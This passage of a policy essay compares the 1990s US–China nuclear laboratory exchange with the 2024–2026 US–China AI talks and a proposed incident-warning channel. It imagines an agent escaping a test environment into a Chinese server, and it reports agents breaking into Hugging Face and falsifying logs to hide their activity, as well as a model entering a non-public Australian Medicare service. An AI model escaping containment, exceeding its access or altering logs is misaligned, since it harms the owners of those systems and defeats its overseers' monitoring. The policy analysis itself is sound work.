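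Comparing companies under the same national law roughly shows how much they decide for themselves. California's law applies to both Anthropic and xAI, yet the Future of Life Institute scores them two points apart, about twice the difference between the American and Chinese averages. The three Chinese companies are within half a point of one another. Chinese law or official expectations may be limiting all three, or they may have run fewer tests, but three companies are too few to tell.

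The bans on Chinese users are company rules, though Anthropic justifies its ban partly by citing Chinese law. It says companies under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. Chinese national security law can therefore limit what Chinese safety researchers learn from Americans, as well as what they may tell them.

That worry applies much more to a company that could use thousands of accounts to copy Claude than to a university team that wants to run 500 questions under supervision. Anthropic could exempt such a team from its own rule without waiting for either legislature to act.

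## The US–China nuclear laboratory exchange of the 1990s

Rivals have done supervised technical work together before, in a field with much stricter secrecy than AI. In the mid-1990s, scientists from the institutes that design American and Chinese nuclear weapons compared ways of guarding nuclear material and built a model security system together near Beijing. Much of what the Americans knew was Restricted Data, and secrecy rules kept the exchange narrow. It collapsed for political reasons in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

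### How the exchange began

Informal contacts came first. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to China's weapons programme, visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico in 1978 and spent the next 16 years arranging visits in both directions. In 1990 he brought five Americans to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that three of the five had links to American intelligence analysis, and that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, so he knows the history well but has a stake in defending it.

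The formal programme dates from July 1994, when Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China. Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, describes how it worked in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Three American weapons laboratories took part, namely Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, joined some projects. Each side paid its own costs.

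### Choosing topics and getting approval

In his letter, Einhorn suggested starting with arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and adding other subjects case by case. The scientists then held workshops in 1996 and 1997 to choose projects, and settled mainly on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, checking compliance with the new nuclear test ban treaty, and export control. A scientist can explain how to detect someone carrying plutonium out of a building without explaining how to make a warhead.

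A committee from the three American laboratories managed the exchange, and a group of officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments, the White House and the arms control agency checked that it fitted American policy. At CAEP, a committee of scientists approved every contact with the Americans. COSTIND, the military body that oversaw CAEP, gave final approval until a reorganisation in spring 1998.

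No government officials took part in the exchanges themselves, which made approval easier in China. Yang advised Hecker to visit as a scientist, because CAEP could then deal with him directly, whereas an official would have to go through COSTIND. After visiting in October 1994, Hecker reported that CAEP's director could approve foreign visits and collaborations himself if they complied with Chinese law and involved no foreign officials. Hecker found his own government's bureaucracy "stifling". He had wanted to include basic science and warhead safety, but the State Department limited the early work to preventing the spread of weapons and safeguarding nuclear material.

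Even an apparently harmless subject could be sensitive. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of vibrations from mining in both countries, to help monitors distinguish mine blasts from nuclear tests. According to Prindle, the Chinese institute that had run measurements for China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders calculate the power of past tests. Presumably, a mine blast of known size would have shown how strongly the local rock carries vibrations, which foreigners could have used to reinterpret their old recordings. CAEP also declined, saying the study was outside its remit.

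Scientists could speak much more freely about how institutions work. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, the Americans explained how weapons scientists help their government decide which nuclear technologies to control. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. One of them said afterwards that China needed a similar arrangement, because "the government has to listen to us".

Hecker found his hosts candid in October 1994, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, but they did not tell him that CAEP carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week. He learned of it only later.

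### The 1998 demonstration in Beijing

The programme's main project was a model security system at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, just outside Beijing. It opened in July 1998, according to *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch 2002). Prindle's article, written shortly before the opening, gives July as the planned date, so Hecker's recollection of June is probably mistaken.

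China had traditionally relied on guards, guns and gates, which are better at stopping intruders than at catching staff who steal. The model system protected a vault-like room containing nuclear material. Card readers and hand-shape scanners controlled who could enter, and radiation detectors at the exits could reveal material being taken out. Inside, bar codes and tamper-resistant seals kept track of each container, and instruments measured its contents without opening it. China supplied the building, the security fence and the measuring instruments, while the United States supplied most of the other equipment. Sandia had already held a two-week course in China on designing such systems.

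The demonstration showed that two rival weapons establishments could build a working security system without discussing warheads, but it did not make any Chinese weapons site safer. Busch reports that the two sides had planned to install some of the measures at operating facilities, but that contacts ended before they could do much.

### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October it widened the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held secret information about the W88, an advanced American warhead carried on submarines.

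The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats adopted the report unanimously on 30 December 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public version of 25 May 1999 said that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", according to the Arms Control Association.

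The committee also criticised the exchange, saying that CAEP managers had visited American laboratories to gather intelligence and that the visits helped China to approach weapons scientists outside official meetings. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, quoted these passages in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) and replied that everyone involved had recognised this risk from the start and acted to control it. Di Capua added that the committee had not discussed those precautions.

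The formal programme is very unlikely to have been the source of the W88 leak, because the informant came forward in 1995, the year the two sides' steering groups began to meet and before the workshops started. The dates do not rule out earlier visits as the source, since Chinese weapons scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since the 1980s.

In April 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage from Chinese espionage for the head of American intelligence. According to Hecker, it concluded that espionage had given China classified warhead information and probably sped up parts of its programme, but that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel recommended assessing the laboratory contacts separately, because they might improve safety and help prevent the spread of weapons. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky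 similarly complained, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, that the Cox report listed alleged losses without weighing them against the benefits of cooperation.

Hecker defends the exchanges, but he gives some support to the critics' claim that they leaked useful knowledge. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons than about how American laboratories train scientists, run experiments and check computer models. After China stopped nuclear testing in 1996, CAEP rebuilt itself broadly on the American model, using simulations and experiments to maintain its warheads. A reviewer who checks each slide for classified facts would not catch this kind of learning. But the exchanges may have added little, because the American approach was widely described in print and many Chinese scientists had trained at American universities.

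The United States also learned about Chinese warhead safety. Hecker and his colleagues concluded from their conversations and visits that China relied on careful handling to prevent accidents, because its warheads apparently lacked some of the safety features built into American ones.

### Whether secrecy or politics ended it

Both governments helped to end the exchange. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Busch wrote in 2002 that the programme had been cleared of involvement in espionage, though his source was an unnamed laboratory official.

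CAEP's weapons scientists kept up unofficial meetings with American academics such as John Lewis of Stanford University. If secrecy rules had been the main obstacle, China should have stopped these meetings too. They concerned policy more than technology, but the Chinese participants knew the same secrets.

The attempt to restart the programme also failed over politics, in a dispute that no change to either country's secrecy law would have settled. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker that he supported renewed cooperation. But General Qian Shaojun, in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu explained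 that many Chinese had believed the Cox report, so even the relatives and friends of the country's leading weapons scientists suspected them of having relied on stolen designs.

Fear of losing secrets still made the accusations powerful. Once Congress believed that China had stolen warhead designs, the laboratories could not easily defend the exchange by citing rules that were supposed to have prevented the theft.

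Civilian cooperation recovered. Los Alamos led another security demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 2005, and American laboratories helped protect radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. NTI, an American non-profit, reports that scientists from the two countries later converted research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to less dangerous fuel. Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear forces, argued in a commentary for Pacific Forum that civilian work was not enough, because the military holds China's largest stocks of weapons material, and he wanted the laboratory programme to resume. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports his suggestion that it begin with less sensitive work.

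### The Chinese request for weapon locks

The exchange never covered permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States had shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed the locks in a public speech in December 1962. A country can tell a rival that such locks exist and why they are useful without handing over a design.

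Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen, and Chinese specialists there asked for help with the technology itself. Agnew took the request to Washington. According to his later account, which Hecker retells, Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

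The officials' legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but a lock is not a weapon. Its ban on helping countries get nuclear weapons applies only to those without them, and China counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy law was probably a more serious obstacle, since a usable design could reveal how the lock connects to the warhead. The evidence for the request rests largely on Agnew's memory, although the 1994 Los Alamos white paper also mentioned China's interest in the locks and speculated that Russia might since have helped.

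*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) argues that technological complexity helps explain why the United States shares some nuclear safety technologies and withholds others. Most accounts stress the political cost of helping a rival and the risk of improving its weapons. Complexity also matters because a country can adopt a simple idea after hearing about it, but experts usually have to work together to pass on the practical skill behind a complex system, and they need enough trust to do so without revealing secrets. Ding contrasts American help for Russia after the Cold War with the refusal to share complex technology with China and Pakistan.

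The refusal after Agnew's visit fits the conventional explanation better than Ding's, because officials turned China down before scientists had tried to work out what they could safely share. Ding's argument fits the 1990s well. Hecker and his colleagues hoped that work on less sensitive subjects would build enough trust to discuss weapon safety, but the exchange ended before that happened.

### What carries over to AI

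The most useful precedent for AI is agreeing on a narrow subject before the experts meet. Participants who know their government has approved a discussion of self-copying tests can prepare for it and don't have to guess whether each answer is allowed. American and Chinese testers could also follow the format of the Beijing demonstration by building a system for monitoring AI agents and trying it on a model with open weights, so that neither side had to supply a secret model.

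The biggest difference between the nuclear exchange and AI dialogue is who owns the secrets. In the nuclear exchange, governments owned them and controlled the laboratories on both sides, so three American laboratories could start work at Einhorn's request. In AI, companies hold most of the secrets. An American official could approve a discussion of an unpublished Anthropic test, but Anthropic would still have to agree. It might refuse because a Chinese company could use the method to compete with it. The weapons laboratories had no customers, so they did not have this worry. Unlike the laboratories, however, companies can publish most of their safety findings without official approval.

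Nuclear security was also unusually easy to separate from weapons. A camera monitoring a vault reveals little about the warheads inside, but a test of an AI model's hacking ability can contain working attacks.

A company that joined a lawful exchange could still face accusations like those in the Cox report, perhaps years later and from politicians who had no part in approving it. It could better protect itself by asking the government to state the exchange's purpose in writing beforehand, and by recording what each side learned. After the nuclear exchange became a scandal, American officials were unwilling to put its benefits in writing.

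AI participants would also have to move much faster. Four years passed between Einhorn's letter and the demonstration in Beijing, whereas developers now replace their leading models within months. A dialogue that took as long to organise would do better to work on test procedures that apply to future models than on any one model's results.

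## The official AI talks of 2024 to 2026 and the incident channel

Secrecy rules had little to do with the slow progress of the official talks between the United States and China. In Geneva in 2024, the two governments disagreed about what to discuss. In 2026 they agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but by early December they had not announced which incidents count or who would send the warnings. Two incidents that summer suggest that warnings would often be late because companies would not yet have noticed what their AI agents had done.

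### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the delegations met on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Neither government chose people who test AI models to lead its delegation.

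Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes but quickly lost them. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing sees as an effort to hold China back.

The official summaries are more polite but describe much the same dispute. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", while the Chinese foreign ministry took "a stern stance" on American restrictions. Both governments still called the talks constructive.

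Neither complaint required anyone to reveal a secret. China's objection to chip controls was already public, and American officials could have used published research to explain their fears about runaway AI. Secrecy may have weakened the American complaint about misuse, because the spokesperson did not say what the misuse was, and the evidence may have come from intelligence. But the Chinese delegation mainly objected to American policy, and more evidence of Chinese misuse would have done little to answer that objection.

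American officials disagree about why the Chinese side showed so little interest. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese leaders cared more about applying AI across the economy than about building artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, so extreme risks seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He says Chinese technologists follow American work closely and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different path. If he is right, the Chinese officials may have understood the danger but preferred to talk about the chips they could not buy. No Chinese participant seems to have given a comparable public account, so the evidence comes mostly from American recollections.

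The two governments did not hold a second round. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society describes as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to mid-2026. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested. Asia Society argues that the channel lapsed mainly because the generalist diplomats who ran it had no technical expertise or authority over advanced models.

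Sullivan's explanation is simpler and probably more important, since a new administration that did not want the talks could have dropped a team of engineers just as easily. The staffing argument has some support, though, because the American AI Safety Institute, a technical body, survived the same change of government under a new name, CAISI, while the State Department post that had helped lead the talks did not.

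### The agreements of 2026

Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed both governments, brought the subject back. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials told the Los Angeles Times they were quietly exploring an emergency channel. One said its form was "yet to be determined".

China's foreign ministry was the first to announce a result, saying on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Some weeks later, Asia Society noted that Washington had still issued no matching statement and took this as an early sign that the American government was less prepared.

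The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported it on 21 September. Three days later, China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade talks, chaired the session. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

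Trump and Xi announced the dialogue and the channel after their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are almost identical. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a two-way channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November" in the White House text and "in November" in the Chinese text. The White House also calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, and says the leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still call it AI. Neither official text defines an incident, which probably matters more than the difference in terms.

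The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides, in the next stage, to share best practices for testing and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

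The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, carried by Global Times, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent gave an American version in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes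 that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Xi's broader phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it.

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place, and neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the session for 27 November and had been working out the agenda and participants in person and online. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the session as due that month, alongside an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposing that it discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

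China had also renewed its complaint from Geneva by then. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department released its rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so the people who would have to agree on an incident threshold are also arguing about chips, tariffs and rare minerals. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders with direct access to both presidents, but a trade dispute could easily interrupt the talks. The two countries need to renew their current trade truce by 10 January.

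### Whether missing institutions matter more than distrust

Drawing on the work of the consultant Paul Triolo, Asia Society accepts that distrust between the two countries is fundamental, but argues that a lack of suitable institutions may be the more immediate obstacle to progress. In its account, even when leaders want to cooperate, neither government has an institution that can turn their agreement into regular work.

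An effective institution would need to test models, have authority over national security, understand the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and reach the top political leaders. In the United States, different agencies do these jobs. CAISI has the most experience testing advanced models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. The White House removed one new head of CAISI four days after his appointment because he had worked for Anthropic. The NSA has far more influence than CAISI, but it is an intelligence agency, which makes it an awkward partner for Chinese officials. The Treasury leads the talks, although AI is outside its usual work and Bessent has only a small staff for it.

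China has a similar problem. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the security services or the army. The commerce ministry can use trade controls but also lacks authority over the others. The experts who understand extreme risks mostly work at institutions such as the Shanghai AI Lab and have no formal mandate to negotiate. Asia Society adds that American officials, including those from CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with these experts, even at international meetings both attended.

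This division makes it easy for the two sides to misunderstand each other. For example, Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. A testing expert might take this as a routine technical point, while a trade or security official might take it as a demand for American technology.

The argument explains the state of the incident channel well. Two presidents endorsed it in September, yet nearly two months later EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it or what either government should do after an alert. But an institution may also be missing because a government doesn't care enough to build it. According to the White House, American agencies met Trump's 60-day deadline for the framework on reviewing new models, and they could presumably have staffed an incident office as quickly if he had asked.

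Two earlier cases also give reason to doubt that institutions matter more than trust. The nuclear laboratories of the 1990s had expert staff, official approval and clear counterparts, but their exchange collapsed after the Cox report. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, and the Chinese side declined. Both defence ministries had the staff and equipment to make the call, so the refusal was a political choice.

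Institutions therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for the channel to work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic. According to VOA, he suggests that the September agreement may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks.

In the institutional argument, secrecy law matters less than distrust or divided authority, but the problems overlap. When no office is responsible for incidents, nobody clearly has the job of deciding which secret or confidential facts to share with the other country. An unsure official may then withhold something that an official with a clear mandate would have quickly approved.

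### An American agent in a Chinese server

Suppose an American company is testing an agent in what it believes is a closed environment. The agent gets out, enters the server of a freight company in Ningbo and copies some customer records. The freight company and the two governments would benefit from a short warning with five pieces of information:

- *The time of the intrusion*, so that the freight company can find the agent's actions among its other records.
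- *The systems touched*, so that it knows what to check and repair.
- *The model*, so that others using it can look for similar behaviour.
- *The cause*, especially whether anyone instructed the agent to break in.
- *Whether the intrusion continues*, so that the freight company can decide whether to disconnect the server.

No organisation is likely to have all of this at first. The table shows who would have each piece after an intrusion in either direction, and which rules might slow its release.

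| Information | Who has it | Possible delay to an American warning | Possible delay to a Chinese warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The AI company and the server's owner | Company approval | Company approval, and official approval if the incident is secret |
| Systems touched | Mostly the server's owner | Company approval | Approval to send stored data to foreign law enforcement |
| Model | The AI company | Company approval | Company approval, and possibly a secrecy review |
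| Cause | The AI company, after an investigation | Trade secrets, or export control of unpublished technical details | Limits on sharing unfixed software flaws abroad |
| Whether it continues | The AI company knows if it has stopped the agent; the owner knows if anyone still has access | Company approval | Company approval, and official approval if the incident is secret |

American law would let the company tell the freight company most of this directly. The time, the model's name and the fact that the agent has stopped are not instructions for making or using anything, so they are probably not "technology" under the EAR. The company owns the relevant trade secrets and can waive its employees' NDAs, but the engineer who first notices the problem would need permission to call Ningbo.

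The cause is harder to share. If the agent used an unknown flaw in the freight company's software, explaining it could involve controlled information, though the export exemptions for incident response would usually cover what is needed to fix it. Those exemptions might not be enough if the server belonged to an organisation on the Entity List. The company could still send that organisation the other four items immediately and apply for a licence to explain the flaw.

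Classification is unlikely to delay the company's own warning. Apart from nuclear weapons information, the government can classify only what it owns, produces or controls, which would not normally include a private company's logs. The government could classify its own analysis, such as a comparison with the NSA's hacking test, which could delay a message sent through official channels. An official could avoid that delay by leaving the analysis out of the message.

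The company may have stronger reasons to wait that are unrelated to secrecy. Breaking into a server is a crime in both countries, and although prosecuting a company for an accident would be difficult, its lawyers may worry that an early warning will be read as a confession. The company may also be unsure that its agent was responsible. The June export order, which came after officials learned of a weakness in Fable 5, also gave American companies a reason to hesitate before reporting a dangerous failure to their own government.

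The company might not have to report the intrusion to anyone. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but that term mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly copied freight records might not qualify.

The freight company could have a much shorter deadline. Under national rules in force since 1 November 2025, an ordinary Chinese network operator must report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. One threshold is the leak of more than a million people's personal information. An operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later.

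China's government could therefore discover an intrusion from the United States into a Chinese server long before the American company learned that its agent was responsible. Investigators would see an American address but would not know that the intrusion was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, in an article that The Straits Times quotes, warns that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The most urgent part of an American warning would be that nobody ordered the intrusion, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

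### A Chinese agent in an American server

Now suppose a Hangzhou company's agent enters a warehouse operator's server in Ohio. The same five facts are useful, and the Hangzhou company again has most of them. But Chinese law makes it much riskier for the company to send them abroad itself.

China's four-hour rule may not apply to the Hangzhou company. The rule is aimed at incidents that damage networks or data and harm the Chinese state, society or economy, but the damaged server is in Ohio and the company's own network is working normally. China's separate 2025 guidance on AI incidents seems a better fit because it is aimed at AI companies, though its categories may not cover an agent that causes harm only in another country. A cautious company would probably tell the regulator anyway, since Chinese officials would be angry to hear the news first from Washington.

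The authorities could then treat the incident as a state secret or work secret. Even if they did not, the Counter-Espionage Law might still cover what the incident reveals about the model's hacking ability. Because the FBI is a foreign law enforcement agency, the company would need approval to give it stored logs. If the agent exploited an unfixed flaw in American software, China's rules on such flaws would let the company explain the flaw to the software's maker but not to the warehouse operator or CAISI.

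The company's safest choice is to inform its own government and wait. Chinese secrecy law would not necessarily delay the warning after that, because the authorities that control the information can approve its release. They might do so quickly if they feared that the United States would mistake the accident for an attack. But they might prefer to say nothing, particularly if the model belonged to a military laboratory.

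The official channel therefore matters more for warnings from China than for warnings from the United States. An American company can usually contact the Chinese victim directly, although it might choose not to. A Chinese company may need its government to send the message because of Chinese secrecy law. A working channel could largely remove this obstacle, since officials would be exchanging information they are already allowed to release.

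If the Chinese model in this example had open weights and a business in Brazil downloaded it to run the agent, the model's developer would have no logs and might never learn of the intrusion. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described an arrangement in which each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. It is unclear whether a Chinese model running on a Brazilian company's computers would count as one of China's. Even if it did, the Chinese government would often have nothing useful to report.

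### How long two real warnings took

OpenAI's agents provided two real tests of how quickly a company can notice and report such an incident. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, together with reports from METR and Redwood Research, another American safety organisation.

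OpenAI identified itself as the likely source four days after the victim went public and a week after the attack ended. Even a perfect hotline to Beijing would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

The second incident took much longer to emerge. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. EconoTimes reports that the model was in an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

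The notice therefore came 72 to 101 days after the intrusion, depending on when in June the intrusion happened. OpenAI took at least a month, and possibly as many as three, to discover it, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia.

No secrecy law obviously explains either delay. The Hugging Face breach mainly involved two companies operating in the United States, so neither Chinese secrecy law nor the need to send a warning abroad caused that delay. OpenAI would not have needed an export licence to tell Australia, a close American ally, when and where the intrusion happened. Companies and governments sometimes ask for silence during an investigation, but there is no public evidence that an agency ordered OpenAI to wait.

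Confidentiality may have had more influence on the detailed reports. OpenAI needed to decide what its outside reviewers could see and publish, and a full description of the attack could have helped others repeat it. OpenAI published the reports 37 days after identifying its agents, which is not surprising for an investigation of this size. But an emergency warning needs only a few facts, and OpenAI could have sent those long before the investigation ended.

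These are only two incidents, both from one company, and both became public. An incident that a company hid for legal reasons would not appear in this evidence. Still, the cases count against the idea that an AI incident becomes known at once and a secrecy law then prevents its disclosure. In the Medicare case, better monitoring of the company's own agents could have saved more time than any change to export control or classification.

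### What the channel still lacks

The governments have not defined which incidents require a warning, and experts suggest different tests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other online resource is a likely trigger. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

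A test based on harm would keep trivial reports off the line, but it could delay a warning until after the most dangerous misunderstanding. Warnings would come earlier under a test based on access, but there would be many more of them. The governments could combine the tests by requiring an immediate warning when an agent enters a government system or critical infrastructure, whatever the damage, and using a harm threshold for everything else. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

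Sisson also separates accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, since a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to report it. Officials receiving a message would need to know which kind of incident it concerned. Sometimes the sender would not know, so the sender should be able to report that the cause is still unknown.

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI is the obvious American candidate. China's CnAISDA is a network without its own testers, so Beijing would have to choose a member of the network or another body, such as the national computer emergency response team. The people on duty must be able to understand server logs and have the authority to send a message at night without first getting approval from other ministries.

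A warning sent through the incident channel can reveal which flaw an agent exploited, how capable an unreleased model is, and how well the victim can detect intruders. Neither government has publicly promised not to use such information for attacks, sanctions or prosecutions. American officials have particular reason to worry about disclosing flaws, because reports of flaws already go to a government ministry under Chinese rules. Chinese officials have similar reason to worry that the NSA would see the flaws they disclose.

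The governments could reduce this risk by keeping the information most useful for an attack off the channel. A warning would include the time, the affected address and whether the agent was still active. The company would report the flaw separately to the software's maker, which both countries' rules generally allow, though American companies may need a licence if the maker is on the Entity List. The governments would also have to agree on how long to keep a warning confidential, since the victim may need to tell its customers.

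A government can only share AI incidents it knows about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then an agreed threshold for telling each other. China's existing rules set short deadlines, but they mainly serve Chinese victims and regulators. California's law applies directly to AI developers, but it gives them 15 days to report in most cases and may not cover an intrusion that injures nobody.

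A more useful rule would require a developer to notify a national office within a day of learning that its agent had entered someone else's system, in any country. The company could report the bare facts first and explain the cause later, as Chinese network operators are already allowed to do. Australia would then have been notified at least nine days sooner. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the intrusion, so developers would also need to be required to monitor their agents and keep logs that the agents cannot alter.
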